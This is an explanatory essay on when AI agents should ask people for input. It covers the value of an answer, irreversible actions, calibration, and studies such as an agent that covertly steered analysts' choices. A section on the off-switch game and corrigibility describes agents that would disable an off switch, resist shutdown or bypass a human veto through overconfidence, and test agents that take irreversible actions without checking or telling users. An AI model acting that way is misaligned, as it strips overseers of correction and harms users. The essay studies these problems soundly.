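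The extra saving comes mainly from searches that are worthwhile only because they free the person for another agent. In one setting of the test with purchasing agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, each search cost 1.5, the first search had a 24% chance of success, and the person was free a quarter of the time. A successful search saved an agent at most 4.6 in waiting, notification and answering, so the first search was worth about 1.1 on average to that agent, less than it cost. But if another agent with no work left was waiting behind it, success also saved the second agent up to 4, which raised the average value of the search to about 2.1, more than it cost.

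The policy with pairwise prices therefore searched 3.6 times for every four tasks, while the other never searched. The pairwise policy asked three questions instead of four and cost 11.2% less on average. There were only ten runs, and the saving varied widely between them, but the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the person was always free, the prices made little or no difference.

The prices also depend on a good estimate of the probability that the person is free. In one simulation, the controller underestimated this probability by 0.2, and the policy that ignored other tasks then did slightly better. People also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, which the model doesn't allow, so queues would be shorter than in the example with ten agents.

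### An answer that is right 90% of the time

In the examples so far, every answer has been correct, except in one brief case where the person was wrong 2% of the time. But people misread questions, remember the wrong convention or answer about a different report. They can also answer only part of what the agent asked, as human operators did in Ask2Decide. Suppose the person who wants the quarterly figures names the right convention only 90% of the time, whichever convention is right.

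If the agent asks and follows the answer, its expected cost is

$$10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 20.$$

This is twice the figure for a perfect answer, but still less than the 30 for guessing. The agent should now ask only if its probability for fiscal quarters is between 0.2 and 0.8, instead of between 0.1 and 0.9.

The agent is more certain after hearing "fiscal" than after hearing "calendar". The person says "fiscal" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which raises the probability of fiscal quarters to 0.955. The person says "calendar" with probability 0.34. Because the agent expected fiscal quarters, this answer raises the probability of calendar quarters only to 0.794, and using them has an expected loss of 20.6.

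After that second answer, it is only just worth asking somebody else. If a colleague is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently, their answer reduces the expected loss from 20.6 to 10.0. This reduction of 10.6 slightly exceeds the cost of asking, which is 10. Asking the same person again is less promising, because whatever caused a mistake the first time may well cause it again.

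When old reports are on file, the agent shouldn't ask a person. A person's answer that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and costs 10, while two old reports that agree multiply the odds by 16 and cost 4. The agent should interrupt a person only if the records lack the information or the person's answer would be much more reliable, and neither is true here.

### When the agent suggests the answer

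The 90% figure describes a person whose mistakes have nothing to do with the agent, but an agent that suggests an answer can make the person's reply less reliable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how strongly an agent's opinion affects experts who are supposed to make the decision.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a study in which fifty specialists in causal inference, who work out whether one thing causes another, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had about an hour to estimate how much an advisory programme helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The work involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would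 favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its opinion had no effect. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Yet more than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

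The 86% isn't an error rate, because both options were reasonable. Some analysts may have been persuaded by good arguments, and others may have just gone along. Cornelißen also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection registration gives. But an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident of the analysis.

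We can use the result to see how a suggestion might affect the value of a question. Suppose that in some share of cases people follow the agent's suggestion regardless of their own preference, and that in the rest they choose independently and agree with it half the time. If they agree with it in 86% of all cases, they follow it regardless in 72%, since 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Now suppose the agent writes, "I plan to use fiscal quarters. Is that right?" A person who wants fiscal quarters says yes. A person who wants calendar quarters also says yes 72% of the time and otherwise corrects the agent. The expected cost of asking is

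$$10 + 0.3 \times 0.72 \times 100 = 31.6,$$

so the agent would do better to guess. The answer is worth only 8.4, down from 30, and it costs 10. A "yes" raises the probability of fiscal quarters from 0.70 to just 0.76, but an agent that takes it at face value will consider the matter settled.

For this question, 72% is probably much too high, because people usually know which quarters they want, while the analysts had to form an opinion as they worked. The question stops being worth asking only if more than two thirds of the people who want calendar quarters go along with the suggestion. That much deference seems more likely for questions about method or taste, where the person has no settled view. Asking such a person may give the agent little more than its own opinion, much as sampling its model a hundred times would.

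A neutral question, such as "Fiscal or calendar quarters?", avoids stating a preference. Suggesting an option could save the person at most the 2 units it takes to answer, while in this example it makes the answer worth 21.6 less. It is less clear how well neutral wording works in practice. The agents in the trial always favoured one option, so the trial has no neutral question for comparison. An agent that has worked with somebody for an hour may also have revealed its preference before it asks.

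A request for approval can't be neutral, because it has to state what the agent plans to do. Approval can still give the agent permission. But if people approve most of what an agent proposes, their approval is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same thing themselves.

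## When in a task an answer is worth most

A correct answer about the quarters is worth 30 only if it arrives before the agent starts writing. Suppose the report takes ten equal steps, all of which depend on the quarters, and the loss of 100 is the work wasted if all ten are wrong. After four steps, an answer can save only the remaining six. The agent has a 0.3 chance of using the wrong quarters, so the answer is now worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. After seven steps it is worth 9, which is less than the loss of 10 from asking, so the agent should finish the report using its guess.

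An answer loses value evenly over a task when each step taken without it wastes as much as the last. But often a single action does most of the damage. If the agent's first step is to send figures to investors, an answer a minute later may be worth very little.

### A higher bar for actions the agent can't undo

In the 1970s, economists studied this problem for land that nobody could restore after development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict a project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. The averages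 leave out what the planners will learn later, which they can use only if they haven't yet built the road.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory will produce one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386, so it should wait.

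The delay alone costs the firm about $27, and learning the new price is worth about $114. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, notes that economists use "option value" for both the value of learning and the net gain from waiting, which is $86 here. An agent deciding whether to wait needs to know the net gain.

If the firm must build now or never, it should build at any cost below $1,100. If it can wait, Pindyck calculates that it should build now only if the cost is below $642. The limit is lower because the firm can't get its money back. Suppose it could return the factory next year for the full $800. Building now would then be worth $414, because the firm would collect this year's income and could return the factory if the price fell. Waiting is worth only $386, so the firm should build now, even though the prices and probabilities haven't changed.

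The general formula is close to one from the theory of information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes $B(0,\theta)$ for the later benefit of leaving the land alone and $B(1,\theta)$ for the later benefit of developing it, where $\theta$ is still unknown. The option value is

$$E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\,E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

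This is the value of perfect information, written with benefits instead of losses, and it can't be negative. Fisher stresses that it is conditional on not having developed the land yet. After development only one option remains, so the information can't improve the decision.

The OECD adds that uncertainty and irreversibility matter in this way only if the decision maker has a chance to learn more. An agent with nothing left to read and nobody to ask gains nothing by waiting. The result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. It can fail when the decision is how much to develop, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that it still holds if information is worth more to a decision maker with more flexibility.

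The threshold for acting without waiting for an answer is easiest to express as a level of confidence. Suppose an answer about the quarters is on its way and the penalty for waiting is 4. If the agent could correct a wrong report at a penalty of 20, it should send the report now if it is more than 80% sure of the quarters. If it can't take the report back and the penalty for a mistake is 100, it should wait unless it is more than 96% sure.

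### What a late correction costs

Most actions lie somewhere between harmless and irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them:

| Class | Example | What a conflicting correction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | reading a file | nothing, because the action changed nothing |
| Reversible | creating a file | the effort of deleting it |
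| Compensable | sending an email | a follow-up message, or a fee in the case of a booking |
| Irreversible | a settled payment | no repair is possible |

Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has done that it can't undo. An agent can read for an hour and lose nothing when a correction arrives, but it can lose a great deal in the second it takes to send an email. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that better planning can't remove the harm from a conflicting email once the agent has sent it. Designers can reduce such harm by giving agents tools with an undo function or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

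In one experiment, agents planned events, arranged trips and published reports using simulated tools. Partway through, the user changed the request in a way that contradicted something the agent had already done. For example, an indoor dinner became an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that ignored the change averaged 1.99, and agents that knew about it from the start averaged 3.79. Agents that went back to the first conflicting action and continued from there averaged 3.07. That was about as good as starting again (3.17), and it discarded 0.8 finished steps instead of 11.4. Going back recovered about 60% of the score lost by ignoring the change, but the agent would have had to know about the change earlier to recover the rest.

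### Supplying the answer at different times

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly answers lose their value. They start from a simple limit. Let $\text{VOI}(0)$ be the value of an answer at the start of a task, and $C(t)$ the share of the work to which the agent has committed itself by time $t$. Then

$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big).$$

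In the ten-step report, $C$ is 0.4 after four steps, so the limit is 30 × 0.6 = 18, the same value as before. The actual value can be lower, because fitting new information into finished work takes effort.

The paper's definition of $C$ needs a small correction. Gulati and colleagues define it as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. By this definition, if the first action depends on that information, $C$ is already 1, and an answer would be worthless with nine steps still to go. The limit makes more sense if $C$ is the share of the whole task that an answer can no longer change, as in the ten-step report.

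Gulati and colleagues expected $C$ to rise at different speeds for different kinds of missing information. A missing goal, such as the format of the result, affects almost everything the agent does, so $C$ should rise quickly. A missing input, such as the location of the data, affects only some steps, and the agent may find it along the way. They also looked at missing constraints, such as a rule about which records to include, and missing background knowledge.

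The experiment used 84 task variants from an existing collection in which the instructions lack something important. The tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). The agents could not ask for the missing information. Instead, they received it in a message that appeared to come from the user, after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, some agents had the information from the start and others never received it. With three attempts per condition and up to four models, there were 6,048 runs.

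The table gives pass@3, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
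| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as doing so at the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table, but without clarification the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. A message at 10% fixed this. By 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first action or two.

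Input information lost its value more gradually. When a task didn't specify which table held the customer records, for example, agents could often find the right one by looking through the database. Agents that received input information 90% of the way through a task scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 without it, but with only 28 combinations of task and model, that is a difference of about two combinations. An agent that uses information properly can't expect to do worse with it, so if the harm is real, it probably comes from how these models handle an interruption when they have nearly finished.

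The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The results for SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. Even 90% of the way through a task, information about a constraint raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and late information about goals and inputs helped too. The paper itself reports no sharp cutoff and rejects the idea that learning a constraint late pushes performance below the level without it. Late information may still help on SWE-Bench Pro partly because an agent can easily rewrite code that nobody is using yet.

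The code-repair results may make late answers look slightly too good, though. Some of the tasks took a fully informed model only one action, so the message arrived at the first action in all five conditions. Each of the three SWE-Bench Pro columns is also based on only 21 to 31 combinations. TheAgentCompany's tasks were too hard to show much about timing. Even with complete instructions, agents passed only 20% of the cases with a goal removed and 29% of those with an input removed.

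Waiting also led to more wasted work. When the message came 90% of the way through a task on TheAgentCompany, 21.7% of the agent's earlier actions did not appear in the fully informed runs, compared with none when it came at 10%. Gulati and colleagues treat this measure as an upper limit on the waste, since an action that a better-informed agent would skip can still teach the agent something.

### When models chose the moment themselves

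In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether and when to ask questions during TheAgentCompany tasks, with 100 sessions per model. Each model's prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the question tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

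That would be far too late for a missing goal on MCP-Atlas, but whether it was too late for these tasks is less clear. On TheAgentCompany, agents that received the goal 10% of the way through succeeded in 11% of cases, and agents that never received it succeeded in 12%, so asking earlier might not have helped here either. Claude also completed more of its sessions than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), although it asked later and less often. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are mainly useful for showing how much models could differ given the same prompt and tool.

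### Why the first moment can be too early

An agent often can't see what is missing until it has looked around, so it can't always ask everything before starting, even if answers lose value as the work proceeds. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) measured this on database tasks with several gaps each. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and run queries, but about 11% when it had only the written task and the question tool.

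One of their tasks shows why. The agent has to filter by an "overall" rating, which seems clear until it opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names. Exploration made the least difference for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the written task. For example, a question about hydrocarbons that also mentions metals contradicts itself, because hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen.

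Elfeki and colleagues designed the gaps to emerge during the work, and they ran this comparison with one model on one type of task, so the 11% isn't a general estimate of what an agent can notice at the start. In everyday requests, more gaps may be visible from the beginning. Still, an agent that had to ask all its questions first would have missed most of what it needed here.

### Look first, then ask before committing

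An agent that notices its doubt about the quarters saves 20 by asking instead of guessing. If it notices the doubt 11% of the time from the request alone, it saves 2.2 on average. If it spends 2 on looking around first and notices the doubt 63% of the time, it saves 0.63 × 20 − 2 = 10.6 on average, which is 8.4 more than without looking.

Looking first can be better even if the agent does some of the work in the process. If it has committed itself to a share $C$ of the work by the time it notices the doubt, looking first is better as long as

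$$0.63\,\big(30(1-C) - 10\big) - 2 > 2.2,$$

which is true if $C$ is below 0.44.

Reading changes nothing, so the agent usually doesn't have to commit to anything. This removes most of the conflict between the two experiments. Gulati and colleagues count opening a file and sending an email as one action each, so an agent that reads for the first fifth of a task appears to ask late. If it hasn't produced anything that depends on the answer, it has lost only time.

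The agent should investigate only until it knows what it needs to ask, then ask before the first action that depends on the answer and would be hard to undo. If the problem is clear from the request, such as a contradiction or an unclear format, the agent should ask at once. While it waits, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

How far an agent should search for gaps in its information depends on what it will do next. Another look is worthwhile if it saves more on average than the effort it takes. Suppose a look takes effort worth 2 units. If asking about a gap would save 20 units, the chance of finding one has to be above 10%. If the next action would delete the only copy of a folder and asking could save 1,000 units, a chance above 0.2% is enough.

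Recent models seem to be better at this. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take actions they could not undo, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search displayed one matching reservation but reported that there were two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs, usually without opening the second record. When the search displayed both records, only six went ahead that often. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest Claude and GPT models in October 2026, opened the second record every time and then never went ahead. More reasoning had a similar effect on an older model, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record less than 10% of the time at low effort and more than 90% at high effort.

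Zhao and colleagues also told 13 of the earlier agents that they could undo the action. Agents that had previously held back then acted more often, which is reasonable, since an agent needs less certainty to take an action it can undo. But the undo function only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. Of the 12 agents that acted despite the reported second match, 11 told the user about the match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

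Searching also has a limit that no model can overcome. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches give the same results whether one record matches or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, the newest models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. To be safe, an agent would have to ask every time, so changing the search is more practical. In a customer-service test, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Requiring the customer's street in the search prevented most of these errors, though the agent had to ask one short question before changing anything.

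## When the agent's own probabilities are wrong

Every rule so far takes the agent's probabilities as given. If they are wrong, the agent can follow the right rule and still fail to ask a human when it should.

Suppose an agent finds two customer accounts that look like duplicates and wants to merge them. Merging gains 10 if the accounts belong to the same customer and loses 30 if they don't. The probability that they match is 0.8, so merging without asking gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. The agent could first ask a manager who approves every correct merger and vetoes every wrong one. If asking itself loses nothing, the average gain rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 6 more than merging without asking.

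Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that the probability is 0.99. It computes an average gain of 9.6 from going ahead and 9.9 from asking, so it values the veto at only 0.3. If a request reduces the gain by 2, the agent will merge the accounts without asking. Its actual average gain is then 2, when asking would have gained 6.

If the accounts match with probability $p$, the veto is worth

$$\min\{10p,\; 30(1-p)\}.$$

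A request that costs 2 is therefore worthwhile if $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.933. An error in the agent's estimate of $p$ does harm only if it moves the estimate across one of these limits. An agent that estimates $p$ at 0.9 still asks, so its error does no harm. An agent that estimates 0.94 loses as much as one that estimates 0.99, because neither asks.

Underestimating the probability loses less in this example. If the true probability is 0.99 and the agent believes it is 0.8, the agent asks unnecessarily and loses 1.7. But it also gets an answer, which can help it correct its estimate, whereas an agent that doesn't ask may never find out that it was wrong.

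### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent does better to leave the switch alone, which depends on the value of a veto.

In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, so that a person can either switch it off or let it continue. The action has some value $U$ to the person, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of $U$. If the person allows the plan exactly when $U$ is positive, waiting beats the better of the robot's other two options by

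$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}.$$

The gain from letting the person decide is 6 for the merger (the smaller of 8 and 6) and 0.3 for the agent that believes 0.99 (the smaller of 9.9 and 0.3). It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information can't hurt, because the person's decision is evidence about $U$. A switch that only lightning could trip would provide no such evidence, so an agent that expected its action to help would do better to disable it.

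People also make mistakes, and an overconfident agent tolerates far fewer of them. Suppose that approval is free but the manager makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether or not the accounts match. For an agent that correctly puts the probability of a match at 0.8, waiting gains 6 − 14$e$, so it should wait unless the manager is wrong more than 43% of the time. An agent that puts the probability at 0.99 will bypass any manager who is wrong more than 2.9% of the time, and one that is certain of a match will bypass anyone who might wrongly refuse.

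An agent can be right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error assumes that people are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and however the person errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person is only partly rational.

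An agent made as unsure as possible would ask about everything or do nothing useful, so designers can't solve the problem that way. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported.

### Errors that the agent's uncertainty leaves out

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this reason to defer can disappear when people need it most. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a person wants by observing them.)

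In Carey's example, the agent doesn't know a number $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The main action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, but in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead. If $\theta$ is 1, the faulty agent expects to gain 54 from an action that loses 50. It still takes the action when ordered to shut down, because by its formula the action is good whatever $\theta$ is. The sign error and $\theta = 1$ occur together in 5% of cases, which adds an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. That is more than the person can gain from all the other cases together.

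The agent is unsure about $\theta$, as the theory recommends, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Carey points out that the theorems assume a correct posterior, while a shutdown button exists for cases where the designers got something wrong.

One reply is that an agent that understands a person's interests can sometimes serve them better by ignoring a mistaken order, so perfect obedience isn't the aim. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey argued. Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the agent follows orders for a while and then checks whether its model would have predicted them. Carey accepts that such checks can catch some errors, but says an agent will still resist correction of the errors the checks miss.

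Designers could instead program the agent to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. In Carey's example, this restores a positive expected value of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the place where the button works if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, even a sound agent shuts down and does no work. If it exactly makes up for what the agent would lose by shutting down, a tiny gain or loss from avoiding the button determines whether the agent avoids it.

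*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee proper shutdown in a one-step version of the game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that this framework ranks its values in strict order and doesn't need the agent to be unsure what people want. Because of this ranking, no gain on the task can outweigh keeping the off switch working, so it makes no difference whether the agent's probability is 0.8 or 0.99. The agent still has to recognise which actions would interfere with the switch.

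Even an agent with the right goal and accurate beliefs may resist if it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this situation. For example, the agent may have seen matching passport numbers on the two accounts, while the manager sees only two different addresses and will veto the merger. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

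For an action that needs permission, a limit outside the agent is safer. For example, a database can block account merges that the manager hasn't approved, whether the agent's probability is 0.8 or 0.99.

### How well agents predict their own success

An agent is well calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Three studies compared models' stated confidence with how often they were right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge finished work on 100 coding tasks, with each model reviewing work by an agent built on the same model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on questions they answered using tools.

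| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, finished coding work | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, finished coding work | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, finished coding work | 61% | 27% |
| Five open-weight models, halfway through research | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answers to questions | about 98% | about 82% |

Claude Fable 5 did better on the questions. When the evidence was easy to find, it was at least 90% confident in 97 answers. Its average confidence in these was 94.5%, and 94.8% were correct. But only 65% of the 20 answers it gave with 80–89% confidence were correct, and it was somewhat overconfident overall when the evidence was harder to find.

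For the merger, an agent that states 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time values the veto at 0.6 when it is worth 5.4. Its operator could correct this by treating every 98% as 82%. But if the agent states about 98% in nearly every case, it will then request approval in nearly every case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that someone who always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which cases are more likely to go wrong.

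To ask selectively, an agent therefore has to give higher probabilities to its successes than to its failures. Researchers measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers scored only 0.51 to 0.58 on finished work. They tended to do slightly better before the work began, at 0.53 to 0.64, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution raised their confidence, but the differences could be due to chance. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence in good and bad work about equally, so simply correcting the probabilities would have helped more.

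Newer models still have trouble judging code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. In a related test, ten agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. A request failed about twice as often if it built on an unnoticed mistake. Rejecting an agent's work can help even without an explanation. Telling the agents only that their work had failed a check, and letting them try one repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

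How early an agent's confidence can be trusted depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, confidence scored no more than 0.60 halfway through but 0.85 at the end, because the agents' confidence halfway through often concerned a line of search they later abandoned. On command-line tasks, where early actions change what is possible later, three of the models already scored 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. For research that changes nothing, it seems better to check confidence at the end and start again if it is low, which Li and colleagues found worked better than intervening along the way. If an agent is about to change something, such as by merging two accounts, its confidence has to be checked before it acts.

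Bad probabilities seem to do more harm than bad decision rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them. The models made roughly the best choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After several failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned more, although they remained overconfident.

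Other signals may be more reliable than the probability an agent states. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from its whole run instead of only its final answer. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that signals from inside the model gave the best predictions in all nine model-task combinations it tested. Training can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the outcome of its household tasks in a text game. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at a given task were going badly, but that may be enough for it to decide at the start whether to ask for help.

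All these studies measure whether an agent expects to succeed, which isn't quite the probability used in the rules for asking. An agent may correctly believe it can write a flawless quarterly report and still be wrong about which quarters the person wants.

### Estimating the odds during the work

Shaikh's Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small language model can hand its task to a stronger one, shows how much harm an estimation error can do. Wald's test takes the likelihood ratio as known, but here the designer has to estimate it by comparing how often a signal appears in successful and failed earlier runs. The signal might be how evenly the small model spreads its probability over possible next words. The small model starts from its usual success rate and uses this ratio to update its estimated chance of success, $\hat B_t$, after each step.

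Let $B_t$ be the probability that the model would reach if it knew the true ratio, and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. Shaikh compares finishing alone with handing over now, and proves that the extra cost of using the estimate is at most

$$L\,E\big[\,|B_t - \hat B_t|\,\big].$$

An error in the agent's probability changes its decision only if the threshold lies between the true and estimated probabilities. The true probability is then closer to the threshold than to the estimate, which limits the harm. In the merger case, each percentage point changes the difference in expected value between acting and asking by 0.3, so believing 0.99 instead of 0.8 can lose at most 19 × 0.3 = 5.7. The actual loss was 4.

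The bound applies to a simple rule that doesn't account for the option to hand over later. Good average calibration isn't enough to make the bound small, because a model can be well calibrated by always giving its usual success rate, without using the signals. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It penalises both miscalibration and a failure to tell cases apart.

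The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of earlier runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The bound also grows with the length of the task, because small errors in the estimated ratio add up.

More data of the same kind won't help if new failures look like old successes. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failures the signals of successful runs. As these rose from zero to 30% of all failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also went from handing over in 47% of cases to 37%, although it needed more help.

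In a small test on 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62% alone. Handing tasks to a stronger model partway through raised this to 75% for about the same amount of generated text, because the small model abandoned many failing attempts early. The stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. It also has no more information about an unstated preference than the small model does, so the agent with the quarterly figures would still have to ask a person.

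### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that doesn't need accurate probabilities. It uses past cases to decide which answers a model should still consider possible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. If conformal prediction leaves only one plausible step, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks for help. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which one to use.

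The designer starts with $n$ past cases in which the right action is known, and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right action. To allow an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up, as the limit. In a new case, the agent keeps every action whose score is within the limit. This guarantees that

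$$P(\text{the right action is among those kept}) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The guarantee holds because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

Suppose an agent gave a probability of 0.99 to merging in each of 99 past cases, and merging was right in 79 of them. The scores are 0.01 in those 79 cases and 0.99 in the other 20. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the limit is the 90th score, which is 0.99, so the agent keeps both "merge" and "don't merge", and asks. Its overconfidence leads to questions instead of errors, but it has to ask every time because it can't tell the cases apart. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, the limit is the 75th score, which is 0.01, so the agent never asks and is wrong about 20% of the time. The guarantee holds in both cases, but never asking gains 4 less per merger than always asking, so the designer still has to choose $\varepsilon$ with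 the losses in mind.

The guarantee is also an average over cases, so an agent could meet it while being right about every routine merger and wrong about most of the unusual ones. It holds only if the right action is on the agent's list, the person answers correctly, and new cases resemble those used for calibration. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, so the error rate applies to the task and not to each step.

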